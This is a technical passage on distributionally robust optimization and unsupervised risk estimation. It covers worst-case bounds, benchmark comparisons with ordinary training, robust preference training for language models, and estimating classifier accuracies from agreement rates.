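This set excludes any change within a clinic and any third clinic. If the smaller clinic starts admitting only its hardest kind of patient, the loss there rises to 2. Designers can also combine different kinds of set. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) develops approximations for problems that use moment, divergence and Wasserstein sets together.

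### When DRO chooses the same classifier as ERM

For classification, a divergence set can leave the designer's choice unchanged. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove this for the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

Let p be a classifier's error rate on the training distribution. All wrong answers have the same loss, so the adversary gains nothing by weighting some of them more than others. Averaging the weights over all wrong answers, and separately over all right ones, leaves the risk unchanged and cannot increase the divergence, because f is convex. The adversary therefore needs only a weight r₁ for wrong answers and a weight r₀ for right ones, and maximizes pr₁ subject to

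pr₁ + (1 − p)r₀ = 1 and pf(r₁) + (1 − p)f(r₀) ≤ ρ.

The classifier affects this problem only through p, so it remains to show that the worst-case error rises with p. Suppose p increases to p′. If p′ is at least as high as the old worst-case error, the new worst case must be higher still, because the adversary always gives wrong answers a weight above 1. If p′ is lower than the old worst-case error, the adversary can reach that error again with weights closer to 1. This uses less divergence than before, so the adversary can use the rest to raise the error further. The classifier with the lowest ordinary error therefore also has the lowest worst-case error.

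For the χ² divergence, the worst-case error is p + √(ρp(1 − p)). Suppose ρ = 0.5 and a minority makes up 5% of the population. Classifier A is wrong about everyone in the minority and right about everyone else, so its error rate is 5%. Classifier B is wrong about 8% of each group. Their worst-case errors are 20% and 27%, so DRO selects A, as ERM does. But if the minority's share rises to 20%, A's error rate rises to 20% while B's stays at 8%. DRO rates B worse because the adversary can give more weight to exactly the people B misclassifies, which no change in the size of the minority would do.

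The theorem applies only while the worst-case error is below 1, which in this example means an ordinary error below two-thirds; above that level, all classifiers tie. The theorem also assumes that the designer minimizes the 0-1 loss directly, but in practice training uses a smoother substitute, such as the logistic loss. Hu and colleagues extend the result to many such losses, assuming unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. The robust model then makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution wherever the adversary's distribution has any weight.

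With limited data and a limited model, the two methods can produce different classifiers. Hu and colleagues show that, for models with a single numerical output, any solution of divergence-based DRO also solves ordinary training with a steeper loss, one that penalizes large errors more. In regression this may provide real robustness, because the designer cares about the same loss in training and in use. In classification the steeper loss is still only a substitute for the error rate, and it makes the model more sensitive to outliers.

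Their remedy is to restrict the adversary to changing the shares of groups that the designer names. For the χ² divergence and a small enough ρ, the worst-case risk is then

R + √ρ · (standard deviation of risk across groups),

where R is the ordinary risk and larger groups count for more in the standard deviation. Classifier A still has a worst-case error of 20%, but B's falls to 8% because its risk is the same in both groups. The designer now chooses B. In tests by Hu and colleagues on census data, grouping by class label cut the worst-case error from 30.4% to 19.1%, while the ordinary error rose from 15.3% to 18.7%. This approach depends on the designer knowing which groups will change in size.

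The theorem does not apply to Wasserstein sets either. The adversary in a Wasserstein set moves examples across the classifier's decision boundary, so the worst-case error depends on how close the examples lie to that boundary and on how many are already misclassified. The theorem also does not apply when the loss itself matters to the designer, as it does for a forecaster who reports probabilities. Duchi and Namkoong judge their models mainly by losses on hard cases. In one of their classification simulations, robust training had a higher average loss than ERM when there was no shift and a lower one after a large shift.

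### Robust satisficing

The designer may have no idea how large a shift to expect, but a clear idea of how much loss is acceptable. Robust satisficing, which Long and colleagues proposed in 2023, starts from that acceptable loss, τ. It chooses the model with the smallest k for which

E_Q[ℓ(θ; Z)] ≤ τ + k · d(P̂, Q) for every distribution Q,

where P̂ is the distribution of the training sample. There is no ambiguity set, and the guarantee weakens steadily as Q moves away from the sample. Long and colleagues call k the fragility of the model.

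This k is the multiplier λ from the Wasserstein dual. DRO fixes the radius r and lets λ adjust, while robust satisficing fixes the acceptable loss τ and minimizes λ. A designer can also fix λ. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Bias and Variance Reduction* (Mehta, Roulet and colleagues, 2023) does this for divergences by penalizing the adversary a set amount per unit of divergence. Because DRO and robust satisficing share the same dual, Wang and colleagues (2025) could show that for convex problems a suitable r and τ lead to the same solution. In such problems, the practical difference is whether the designer finds r or τ easier to choose.

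*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the methods with the loss |1 − xz|, where the designer chooses x between 0 and 1. Every training observation has z = 1, so ERM gives x = 1, with zero training loss. DRO gives the same result for any radius below 1. Robust satisficing with an acceptable loss of 0.6 gives x = 0.4, which has a fragility of 0.4. The table shows what happens if z takes a new value in use.

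| New value of z | Loss, ERM and DRO | Loss, robust satisficing | Guarantee, robust satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| −1 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Robust satisficing performs worse when there is no shift and better after a large one. How much better depends on the direction of the shift, and the guarantee has to cover the worse direction.

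Li and colleagues also prove bounds on the error in the target environment, meaning the distribution the model meets in use. They measure this error as the excess over the lowest risk that any decision could achieve there. Earlier theory mostly bounded the error without a shift or in the worst case over the ambiguity set. Those bounds only got worse as the radius increased, so they could not show when a larger radius would help. Let d be the distance between the training and target distributions, and let L be the greatest rate at which the loss can change as z moves. Apart from sampling error and a term common to all three methods, the bounds are:

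- ERM: L · d
- DRO: L · max(d − r, 0) + Λ(r)
- Robust satisficing: k · d + ε

Here Λ(r) is the most a shift of size r could add to the risk of the decision that is best for the training distribution. The tolerance ε is the gap between the acceptable loss and the lowest achievable training loss. In exchange for a penalty, DRO shortens the distance that counts against the designer, and robust satisficing lowers the rate, since k is never larger than L.

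The penalty can cancel the benefit, because Λ(r) can be as large as L · r. The DRO bound is then no lower than the ERM bound, as in the example above, where the two methods choose the same x. DRO has the better bound only if the best decision for the training distribution is less sensitive to shifts than the steepest loss would imply.

Li and colleagues then compare DRO with robust satisficing when the designer knows something about the shift. If the designer knows its size but not its direction, the bounds favour DRO, because the radius can match the size exactly. If the designer knows the direction but underestimates the size badly enough, the bounds favour robust satisficing. A guess of at most 1 − k/L times the true size is low enough, so with k/L = 0.4, a guess of 60% or less of the true size is sufficient. When the guess is correct or too high, the theory does not clearly favour either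 method.

These comparisons are between upper bounds on error, so the method with the lower bound may still have the higher error in a particular case. The proofs still assume that the data, the loss and the slope of the loss are bounded.

### When the data do not determine the worst case

So far, the designer could compute the worst-case risk once the ambiguity set was fixed. But some sets depend on facts that the training data do not reveal. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, 2025) studies this problem in a linear model with hidden causes.

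In the tutoring example, the true effect τ is 0.3, but motivation raises the slope in the training data to 0.5. Now a new programme gives students extra tutoring regardless of their motivation, in amounts with a mean square of γ. If the designer predicts scores with slope b, the mean squared error exceeds its lowest training value by

γ(τ − b)² + (b − 0.5)².

The designer doesn't know τ, because every value of τ is compatible with a training slope of 0.5 for some strength of the link between motivation and tutoring. Kostin and colleagues therefore take the worst case over all compatible values as well as over all permitted shifts. If the designer assumes only that τ lies between −1 and 1, the worst case for a positive b is

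γ(1 + b)² + (b − 0.5)².

Keeping the training slope of 0.5 gives 2.25γ, while ignoring tutoring (b = 0) gives γ + 0.25. Once γ reaches 0.5, ignoring tutoring is the best choice. Kostin and colleagues prove that, in general, the best model for large shifts does not use the directions in which the data have never shifted. Even this model's worst-case risk grows in proportion to γ, and no algorithm can avoid that.

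Protecting against the worst case makes the error much larger if that case doesn't occur. With γ = 1 and the true effect of 0.3, the training slope adds only 0.04 to the error, while ignoring tutoring adds 0.34. The designer also chooses the limits of −1 and 1, just as they choose the bound M on a violation of a moment condition. Without such limits, the worst-case error would be infinite. Training data from an earlier programme of the same kind would help much more, because they would reveal τ, as an instrument would.

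Existing robust methods usually assume that future shifts will resemble those in the training data. Anchor regression, for example, guards against stronger versions of the shifts already seen. It works well when that assumption holds, but Kostin and colleagues find that when the shifts are entirely new, its worst-case risk grows at the same rate as that of ordinary least squares. They also tested the methods on gene activity in single cells. Each model predicted one gene's activity from that of three others, after training on normal cells and cells with one of those three switched off. Anchor regression and a related method did best when the test cells had the same gene switched off. As the share of test cells with a different gene switched off increased, the existing methods fell further behind the method that allowed for unknown effects.

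## How robust training performs on real distribution shifts

Distributionally robust optimization's (DRO's) guarantee holds only inside its ambiguity set, so researchers have compared DRO with ordinary training (empirical risk minimization, or ERM) on data from new hospitals, states and years. DRO has helped most when the training data already contained enough of the cases that later mattered, especially when the designers knew which groups those cases belonged to. On most other real shifts, it has done no better than well-tuned ERM.

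### Early results

Duchi and Namkoong tested DRO with a χ² set on three real datasets. In the first, they trained classifiers on 60,000 images of handwritten digits after replacing up to 10 percent of them with typed digits. Nothing in the training data marked which images were typed. The table gives the error rates on new typed digits.

| Share of typed digits in training | ERM | DRO |
|---|---|---|
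| 0% | 17.35% | 16.78% |
| 0.1% | 12.14% | 10.40% |
| 1% | 6.01% | 5.18% |
| 10% | 2.10% | 0.61% |

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) raised the error on handwritten digits by at most 0.2 percentage points, keeping it below 1 percent. But it greatly reduced the error on typed digits, in relative terms, only when a tenth of the training images were typed. Including typed images in the training data helped more than switching to DRO. With standard empirical risk minimization (ERM), including 600 typed images, or 1 percent of the total, cut the error on typed digits by 11 percentage points, while switching from ERM to DRO without any typed images cut it by about half a point.

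The second dataset records violent crime rates and 122 other characteristics of American communities. Over 50 random splits of the data, DRO's median error was similar to or slightly higher than regularized ERM's, but its largest errors were much smaller. The third contains photographs of 120 dog breeds, and a prediction counted as correct if the true breed was among the model's top five guesses. On each model's hardest breed, accuracy was 3 percent with ERM and 17 percent with DRO. Overall accuracy also rose, from 28 to 38 percent, which is surprising because DRO is supposed to give up some average performance. Duchi and Namkoong suspect that DRO partly acted as regularization, so robustness may not explain the whole gain.

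These experiments provide more evidence about hard cases than about natural shifts, because Duchi and Namkoong built the mixture of digits themselves, and in the other two tests the training and test data came from the same source.

Group DRO trains a model to minimize the loss on whichever known group has the highest loss. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2020), Sagawa and colleagues found that it failed when they applied it naively to large neural networks. With stronger regularization, it raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks.

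Two benchmarks from 2021 tested robust methods on a wider range of shifts. For DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained image classifiers on several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and paintings, and tested them on a domain they had left out. They tuned every method in the same way, and none beat ERM by more than about one percentage point on average. For WILDS, Koh and colleagues collected shifts that arise in practice. On tissue slides from a hospital that was absent from the training data, group DRO reached 68 percent accuracy and ERM 70 percent. Another task was to detect toxic online comments, where the groups were comments that mention particular identities, such as a religion or race. Unlike the hospital, these groups all appeared in the training data, and group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group from ERM's 56 percent to 70 percent.

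### Census and traffic data

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger comparison on American census records and traffic data. They trained models on data from one place or period and tested them on data from another. The 22 methods included DRO with a χ² set, DRO for the worst subpopulation of a given size, versions of both that resist outliers, and group DRO. For each shift, they tried 200 settings of every method and kept each method's best setting, judged on held-out data from the training distribution.

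Accuracy can fall because only the inputs change (covariate shift) or because the relation between inputs and outcome changes, so that people with the same recorded characteristics now earn different amounts. To separate these causes, Liu and colleagues compared losses on the kinds of cases found in both distributions. The table shows the results for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The last column covers all methods and settings, and gives the share of variation in accuracy on the new data that accuracy on the original data predicts.

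| Prediction task and shift | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share of fall due to a changed relation | Predictable variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 51% |
| High income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 19% |
| Recent house move, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 37% |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 38% |
| Severe accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 4% |
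| Public health insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 75% |
| High income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 84% |

Liu and colleagues created the last shift by resampling because they found few natural examples in which mainly the inputs changed. Performance fell by more than 8 percentage points in 169 pairs of distributions. In 87 percent of those pairs, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes accounted for over half of the fall.

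The DRO methods were competitive on the taxi, house move and age shifts but fell behind on the other four. Tree ensembles such as XGBoost did well on six of the seven. They lost about as much accuracy as other methods when the distribution changed, so their advantage probably came from fitting the original data better.

This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training method from that of the model type, because the DRO methods trained neural networks while the tree ensembles used ordinary training. Namkoong's talk on the same project, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, analyzes 10,000 DRO models that varied in both model type and ambiguity set. Model type mattered far more, and the effect of the ambiguity set was inconsistent from one outcome to another. In 2026, Liu and colleagues published an expanded version of the study in *Management Science*,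 with 45 methods, 172 pairs of distributions and 90,000 configurations. They again found robust methods no better than ordinary ones.

DRO and the tree ensembles both improved markedly when Liu and colleagues chose the methods' settings using labelled data from the new distribution. Some of the trained DRO models were therefore good, but the researchers could not tell which ones from the training distribution alone. This result does not favour DRO in particular, because a designer with such labelled data can use it to tune any method.

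*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) suggests the simpler rule of choosing the model that is most accurate on ordinary test data. This was usually sensible, because accuracy before and after the shift had a correlation of 0.81 across 15 tasks and 19 types of model, including DRO and group DRO. The rule also works well for the age shift in the study by Liu and colleagues, but it is almost useless for accidents in Oregon, where accuracy in California explains only 4 percent of the variation in accuracy.

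### Why robust training often fails to help

One cause is that the real shift lies outside the ambiguity set. When the training images included no typed digits, reweighting could not add any, and DRO lowered the error by only about 3 percent of its original value. When a tenth of the training images were typed, the adversary could give them more weight, and DRO lowered the error by 71 percent.

A set can also be so wide that the model is trained for shifts that never happen. Namkoong found that the worst-case distribution for a DRO model trained on California did not match real target states. The team's tree ensembles, trained on a worst-case distribution from DRO to predict public insurance coverage, improved the lowest accuracy among 50 target states but were much less accurate across the states as a whole. DRO did not reliably help even the worst state on other outcomes. Hu and colleagues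 also proved that, in classification, a divergence set can lead to the same classifier as ERM.

Li and colleagues isolated the effect of excessive width in a simulation of ten stores that order stock before they know the demand. The stores anticipated the direction in which demand would rise but had to guess by how much. When they guessed too low, using DRO generally cost less than using ERM, which led them to order too little. When they guessed too high and stock was cheap, DRO led them to order so much that it cost substantially more than ERM. This disadvantage shrank when stock was expensive, because DRO then led to smaller orders.

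Outliers can also dominate the worst-case loss. Suppose 1 percent of training labels are wrong, and a good model has a loss of 5 on those examples and 0.1 on the rest. If a designer trains the model to minimize loss on the worst 2 percent of examples, half of that group has wrong labels and accounts for 98 percent of its total loss. The model can reduce that loss mainly by fitting the wrong labels or by becoming less confident about everything. *DORO* (2021) reports that DRO performed relatively poorly and was severely unstable on large real datasets with changing subpopulations, and identifies outliers as a direct cause. It proposes ignoring some of the examples with the highest losses, but as with the large hospital bills in the section on corrupted data, some of those examples may be real members of a small minority.

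Outliers are unlikely to explain all of the disappointing results on tabular data, because Liu and colleagues also tested outlier-resistant versions of DRO and still found no consistent gain.

Designers may also lack labels for the groups that matter. For group DRO, Liu and colleagues grouped people by sex in the census tasks and grouped the data by hour of the day in the traffic tasks. Most of the shifts were between places, so protecting the worst group by sex or hour may have done little. Namkoong also tried DRO sets that allow only selected variables to shift. The choice of variables strongly affected performance, so a designer needs to know something about the shift in advance.

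Even a little information of this kind can help. In a simulation by Duchi and Namkoong, the relation between inputs and outcome varied gradually across the population, and the most extreme group never appeared in the 1,000 training examples. They chose the DRO settings using 100 extra observations from a group halfway towards that extreme. The resulting model did well on the extreme group and lost little accuracy on average.

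Large neural networks raise a different difficulty because they can fit every training example. Suppose 95 percent of the cows in a set of photographs stand on grass and 5 percent stand on a beach. A network might learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow and memorize the few beach photographs. Its training loss is then close to zero in both groups, and therefore under any weighting of them. Group DRO has no large loss left to reduce, even though the network will misclassify new photographs of cows on beaches.

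This is why Sagawa and colleagues needed stronger regularization. They penalized large weights more heavily or stopped training early, which prevented the network from memorizing the rare cases. The groups' losses then stayed far enough apart for group DRO to focus on the group with the highest loss.

In some problems, ERM's choice is hard to improve on. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (2026) finds that ERM tends to perform well under moderate shifts when constraints leave few options. For example, if a delivery firm has only three feasible routes, the same route will often be best before and after a modest change in demand.

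### Preference data for language models

Developers of language models have recently applied DRO to training on human preferences. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. In each pair, a label marks the response that someone preferred, and training makes that response more likely relative to the other. Standard DPO minimizes the average loss over these pairs, so it is a form of ERM.

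*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) compares DPO with a robust version on a 7-billion-parameter model, using 400,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback dataset. The radius of the ambiguity set is the share of probability that the adversary may move, so a radius of 1 allows any distribution. The first column shows scores on data from the same source as the training data, and the other two show scores on different benchmarks.

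| Radius | Unified-Feedback | HHH Alignment | MT Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard DPO) | 69.5 | 75.5 | 67.7 |
| 0.1 | 69.7 | 77.3 | 67.9 |
| 0.4 | 71.5 | 80.6 | 72.1 |
| 0.8 | 72.1 | 79.6 | 73.1 |
| 1.0 | 69.6 | 70.8 | 73.2 |

Moderate radii improved all three scores. The largest radius gave the best score on MT Bench but a score 4.7 points below standard DPO on HHH Alignment, so no single radius was best on both. Part of the gain probably has little to do with distribution shift, because the score on the original source also rose by up to 2.7 points.

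*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) applies divergence sets to short spans of text within a response. The robust method beat the version without distributionally robust optimization on most of the paper's mathematics and coding benchmarks under distribution shift.

Researchers disagree about which part of the preference data needs protection. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that the labels do. Developers can collect more prompts and responses, but people will still disagree about which response is better, and automated judges will make mistakes. The paper therefore limits its ambiguity set to the labels, which also adds very little computation.

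Jian and Yang (*TPO*, 2026) argue that protecting against shifts in one part of the data leaves the model exposed to shifts in the others. Their uncertainty set has a separate radius for each of three changes: the mix of user groups, the prompts within each group, and the preferences for a given pair of responses. They describe the results as superior or competitive across several kinds of shift. For a simplified class of models, they prove that their estimate approaches the best robust solution as data accumulate. The error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the smallest group's size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data from that group.

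Their set leaves the distribution of response pairs for each prompt unchanged, because the training data contain a fixed collection of responses. A deployed model writes its own responses, which may differ from those in the collection, and no choice of the three radii covers this change.

These results are more encouraging than those for tabular data, but they come from the methods' developers. Early gains for other robust methods often disappeared in comparisons like that of Liu and colleagues, which applied the same tuning rules to many existing methods.

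### Training on broader data

A designer can also train on a wider range of data without explicitly assuming anything about the shift. Namkoong argues that only larger training sets, not changes to the training algorithm, have provided robustness in image recognition. The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford and colleagues trained in 2021 on 400 million images and captions from the internet. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs, CLIP matched the 76 percent accuracy of a conventional network trained on ImageNet. On sketches of the same kinds of objects, CLIP scored 60 percent and the conventional network 25 percent.

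The internet contains many sketches, so the test was probably less of a shift for CLIP. Broad training relies on the unstated assumption that the data cover the cases that will arise. Image models have often done better with this assumption than with an explicit ambiguity set, but it gives no limit on the loss when it fails, and checking it would mean searching an enormous dataset.

More data of the same kind helps less when the relation between inputs and outcome has changed. In the shift from California to Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues found that this relation had changed most for college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education. They suspected that language was responsible, since these jobs depend on communication and most people in Puerto Rico speak mainly Spanish. The original data did not include English proficiency. When they added it from the census,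 XGBoost's accuracy in Puerto Rico rose from 71.4 to 79.7 percent, and the gap with California shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 percentage points. Adding the same variable made no significant difference in South Dakota.

Another experiment added 250 labelled records from Puerto Rico to the training data. Accuracy improved more when the records came from the group where the relation had changed most than when they were chosen at random. Collecting such data can be expensive, and it is impossible before anyone knows where the model will be used.

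### Where DRO still has an advantage

The case for DRO is strongest when a model has to serve several known groups that all appear in the training data. The shift is then a change in the groups' shares, which group DRO covers by construction. The gain can be large, as it is for the toxic comments in WILDS. Namkoong likewise sees DRO's practical value in shifts that a designer can describe briefly, such as changes across demographic groups.

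The model itself can cause such a change. Namkoong gives the example of an autocomplete service that works badly for a minority of its users. Some of them stop using it, so the next round of training data contains fewer examples of how they write, and the service gets worse for those who remain. Hashimoto and colleagues (2018) showed that DRO can interrupt this cycle by keeping the loss low for the minority from the start, even without labels showing who belongs to it.

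DRO can also help when some errors cost much more than others. Li and colleagues simulated a seller of two products, where running out of one cost much more than running out of the other. The seller knew how far average demand would shift but not in which direction. Under DRO, the seller ordered more of the product whose shortages cost more. This raised costs slightly when demand grew for the other product, but saved much more when demand grew for the one with costlier shortages. Over 500 random directions, DRO's advantage over ERM tended to grow with the size of the shift.

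## Estimating a model's error rate without labels

Robust training is meant to keep a model's risk low on a new distribution, but a designer also needs to know how high that risk is. The direct way to find out is to label a sample of new cases and count the mistakes. When labels are too slow or expensive to collect, researchers can try to estimate the risk from unlabeled data, which is called unsupervised risk estimation. Every such method needs an assumption that connects the missing labels to something observable.

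### Why the task needs assumptions

Suppose a classifier flags patients as sick when a blood test is positive. In the training data half of the patients are sick, and the classifier flags 90% of the sick patients and 30% of the healthy ones. It therefore flags 60% of all patients, and its error rate is 20%. At a new clinic it flags 36% of patients, and nobody has checked who is sick.

The 36% figure alone is compatible with any error rate. The error rate is zero if the flagged patients are exactly the sick ones, and 100% if they are exactly the healthy ones. Testing more patients would make the figure more precise but would not narrow this range, because unlabeled inputs carry no information about how labels depend on them.

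Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose a researcher knows the whole labeled training distribution and the whole distribution of new inputs. The researcher can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if this knowledge, combined with the researcher's assumptions, also determines how labels depend on inputs in that data. Identifying the accuracy is therefore as hard as identifying the best possible classifier.

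Two common assumptions give different answers for the new clinic. Under covariate shift, patients with the same test result are as likely to be sick as before. In the training data, a quarter of flagged patients were healthy and an eighth of unflagged patients were sick, so the new error rate is

0.36 · 0.25 + 0.64 · 0.125 = 17%.

Under label shift, the share of sick patients changes, but the test still flags 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. If π is the share of sick patients, 0.9π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.36, so π is 10% and the error rate is

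0.1 · 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.3 = 28%.

Both answers fit the same data. Garg and colleagues use a similar example to show that no single method can be right under both kinds of shift. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a related limit for prediction sets, sets of labels meant to include the true one. Guarantees without labels are still possible under covariate shift, label shift or another stated link between the two distributions.

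### Observers with unknown error rates

A researcher who has several predictions for each case can also estimate error rates from how often the predictions agree. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to do this for medical records. Their method estimates each observer's error rates when several observers record the same fact about each patient, all of them make mistakes, and nobody knows the true answer.

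Their model gives each observer a confusion matrix, a table of how often the observer records each answer for each true answer. The retained assumption is conditional independence: once we know the true answer, one observer's mistakes carry no information about another's. The probability of seeing the answers r₁, r₂ and r₃ together is then

p(r₁, r₂, r₃) = Σⱼ p(y = j) · p(r₁ | y = j) · p(r₂ | y = j) · p(r₃ | y = j),

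where y is the true answer and the sum runs over its possible values.

The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm fits this model by alternating between two steps. It first uses the current confusion matrices to compute the probability of each true answer for each patient. It then uses these probabilities to re-estimate the matrices and the overall share of each answer. Suppose three observers are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, the first records A, the others record B, and both answers are equally common. The probability that the truth is A is

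0.9 · 0.2 · 0.3 / (0.9 · 0.2 · 0.3 + 0.1 · 0.8 · 0.7) = 49%,

so the best observer's answer almost balances the other two, whereas a majority vote would simply choose B. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm a "slow but sure" way to find the maximum likelihood estimates.

Researchers now apply the same model to language models that label text or judge other models' answers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests using it when at least three such raters differ in reliability and agree only modestly. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) objects that judges with overlapping training data are unlikely to make independent mistakes.

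### Three accuracies from three rates of agreement

With two possible labels, we can recover the accuracies by hand. Suppose three classifiers make independent errors, and each is equally accurate on both classes. Their accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%, but the researcher sees only their predictions. Two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rates of agreement are

- first and second: 0.9 · 0.8 + 0.1 · 0.2 = 74%
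- first and third: 0.9 · 0.7 + 0.1 · 0.3 = 66%
- second and third: 0.8 · 0.7 + 0.2 · 0.3 = 62%

To work backwards, code the labels as +1 and −1. Let y be the true label, rᵢ the prediction of classifier i, and aᵢ = E[rᵢy]. The product rᵢy is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so aᵢ is the accuracy minus the error rate, and the accuracy is (1 + aᵢ)/2. Since y² is always 1 and the errors are independent,

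E[rᵢrⱼ] = E[(rᵢy)(rⱼy)] = aᵢaⱼ.

The left side needs no labels, because it is the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement. The three observed rates therefore give

a₁a₂ = 0.48, a₁a₃ = 0.32 and a₂a₃ = 0.24.

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves only a₁:

a₁² = (0.48 · 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64.

So a₁ is 0.8, and the first classifier's accuracy is 90%. The other two equations give a₂ = 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 and a₃ = 0.32/0.8 = 0.4, which correspond to accuracies of 80% and 70%.

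The square root could also be −0.8. The accuracies would then be 10%, 20% and 30%, which produce exactly the same rates of agreement. The researcher has to rule this out by assuming that the classifiers are better than chance on average.

*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this triplet method to create training labels from several unreliable sources. For finding interviews with a politician in television footage, for example, one source might be a face detector and another a search of the captions for the politician's name. With more than three sources, the system solves the equations for every suitable triplet and takes the mean or median. It learned the sources' accuracies 170 times faster on average than earlier systems and produced labels of the same or higher quality.

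Two classifiers are not enough to determine the error rates, because the single equation a₁a₂ = 0.48 has many solutions. Both might be about 85% accurate, or one might be perfect and the other 74% accurate. If both are better than chance, neither can be less than 74% accurate, so two classifiers still give an upper bound of 26% on each error rate. Epidemiologists can identify the error rates of two diagnostic tests using two populations, a method that *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* attributes to Hui and Walter. The disease must be more common in one population than in the other, each test must have the same error rates in both populations, and the tests' errors must be independent given whether the animal has the disease.

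Classifiers are often more accurate on one class than on the other, so each has two unknown accuracies. Three classifiers therefore give seven unknowns, the six accuracies and the share of cases in the first class. Their predictions can form eight patterns, whose frequencies must add up to one, so seven frequencies are free and provide seven equations. Seven equations are just enough to find the unknowns, with none left over to test whether the errors are independent.

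When classifiers have unequal accuracies, the covariance between two classifiers' predictions is still the product of two numbers, one for each classifier. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) uses this to rank classifiers by balanced accuracy, the average of a classifier's accuracies on the two classes. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) also uses averages over three classifiers at a time to recover the accuracies themselves.

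### From right and wrong answers to continuous losses

Many models output a probability for each class, and developers train them on the log loss, −log of the probability given to the true class. Dawid and Skene's matrices cannot describe such outputs, because a list of k scores can take infinitely many values. The number of examples needed to estimate the full joint distribution of those scores grows exponentially with k.

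Steinhardt and Liang avoid this by leaving the distribution of the scores unspecified and using only certain averages, as the generalized method of moments does. They make a three-view assumption, which has two parts. The first is that the input x splits into three views, x₁, x₂ and x₃, that are conditionally independent given the label y. The second is that the loss splits in the same way:

L(θ; x, y) = A(θ; x) − f₁(θ; x₁, y) − f₂(θ; x₂, y) − f₃(θ; x₃, y).

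Here θ is the model's parameters, and A does not depend on the label. For example, a model might diagnose one of k diseases from an X-ray, a blood test and a questionnaire. Three neural networks each take one of these inputs and give every disease a score, fᵥ. The model adds the three scores for each disease and converts the sums into probabilities. Its log loss then has the required form, with A as the term that makes the probabilities add up to one. Independence would mean that, among patients with the same disease, the X-ray does not help predict the blood test. Only the scores need to be independent, not the raw inputs. A model with more than three views can merge them into three.

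The unknowns in the risk are the shares of the classes, πⱼ, and three conditional risk matrices:

(Mᵥ)ᵢⱼ = E[fᵥ(θ; xᵥ, i) | y = j].

Each entry is the average score that view v gives to class i when the true class is j. If the views output single predictions instead of scores, these are ordinary confusion matrices. The risk depends only on the diagonal entries, which are the average scores for the true class:

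R(θ) = E[A(θ; x)] − Σⱼ πⱼ [(M₁)ⱼⱼ + (M₂)ⱼⱼ + (M₃)ⱼⱼ].

A researcher can estimate the first term directly from unlabeled data. The rest requires solving for πⱼ and the three matrices.

### Solving the moment equations

Let hᵥ be the list of k scores from view v, and let mᵥⱼ be column j of Mᵥ, the average of that list when the true class is j. The symbol ⊗ means the table of all products of the entries of two or three lists. Within one class the views are independent, so the average of a product equals the product of the averages. Averaging over the classes then gives three kinds of moment equation:

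- E[hᵥ] = Σⱼ πⱼ mᵥⱼ
- E[hᵥ ⊗ hᵤ] = Σⱼ πⱼ mᵥⱼ ⊗ mᵤⱼ, for two different views v and u
- E[h₁ ⊗ h₂ ⊗ h₃] = Σⱼ πⱼ m₁ⱼ ⊗ m₂ⱼ ⊗ m₃ⱼ

Sample averages provide the left sides without labels. The last equation describes a three-dimensional table, or tensor, as a sum of k simple tables, one for each class. Tensor decomposition recovers those simple tables. With only two views, the simple tables are not unique, because many different sets of them add up to the same two-dimensional table. A third view generally makes them unique.

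Suppose the two classes in the three-classifier example, A and B, are equally common. The first table below shows how often each combination of predictions by the first two classifiers occurs. The second counts only the cases in which the third classifier predicts A.

| First classifier, second classifier | A, A | A, B | B, A | B, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 0.370 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.370 |
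| Third classifier predicts A | 0.255 | 0.075 | 0.055 | 0.115 |

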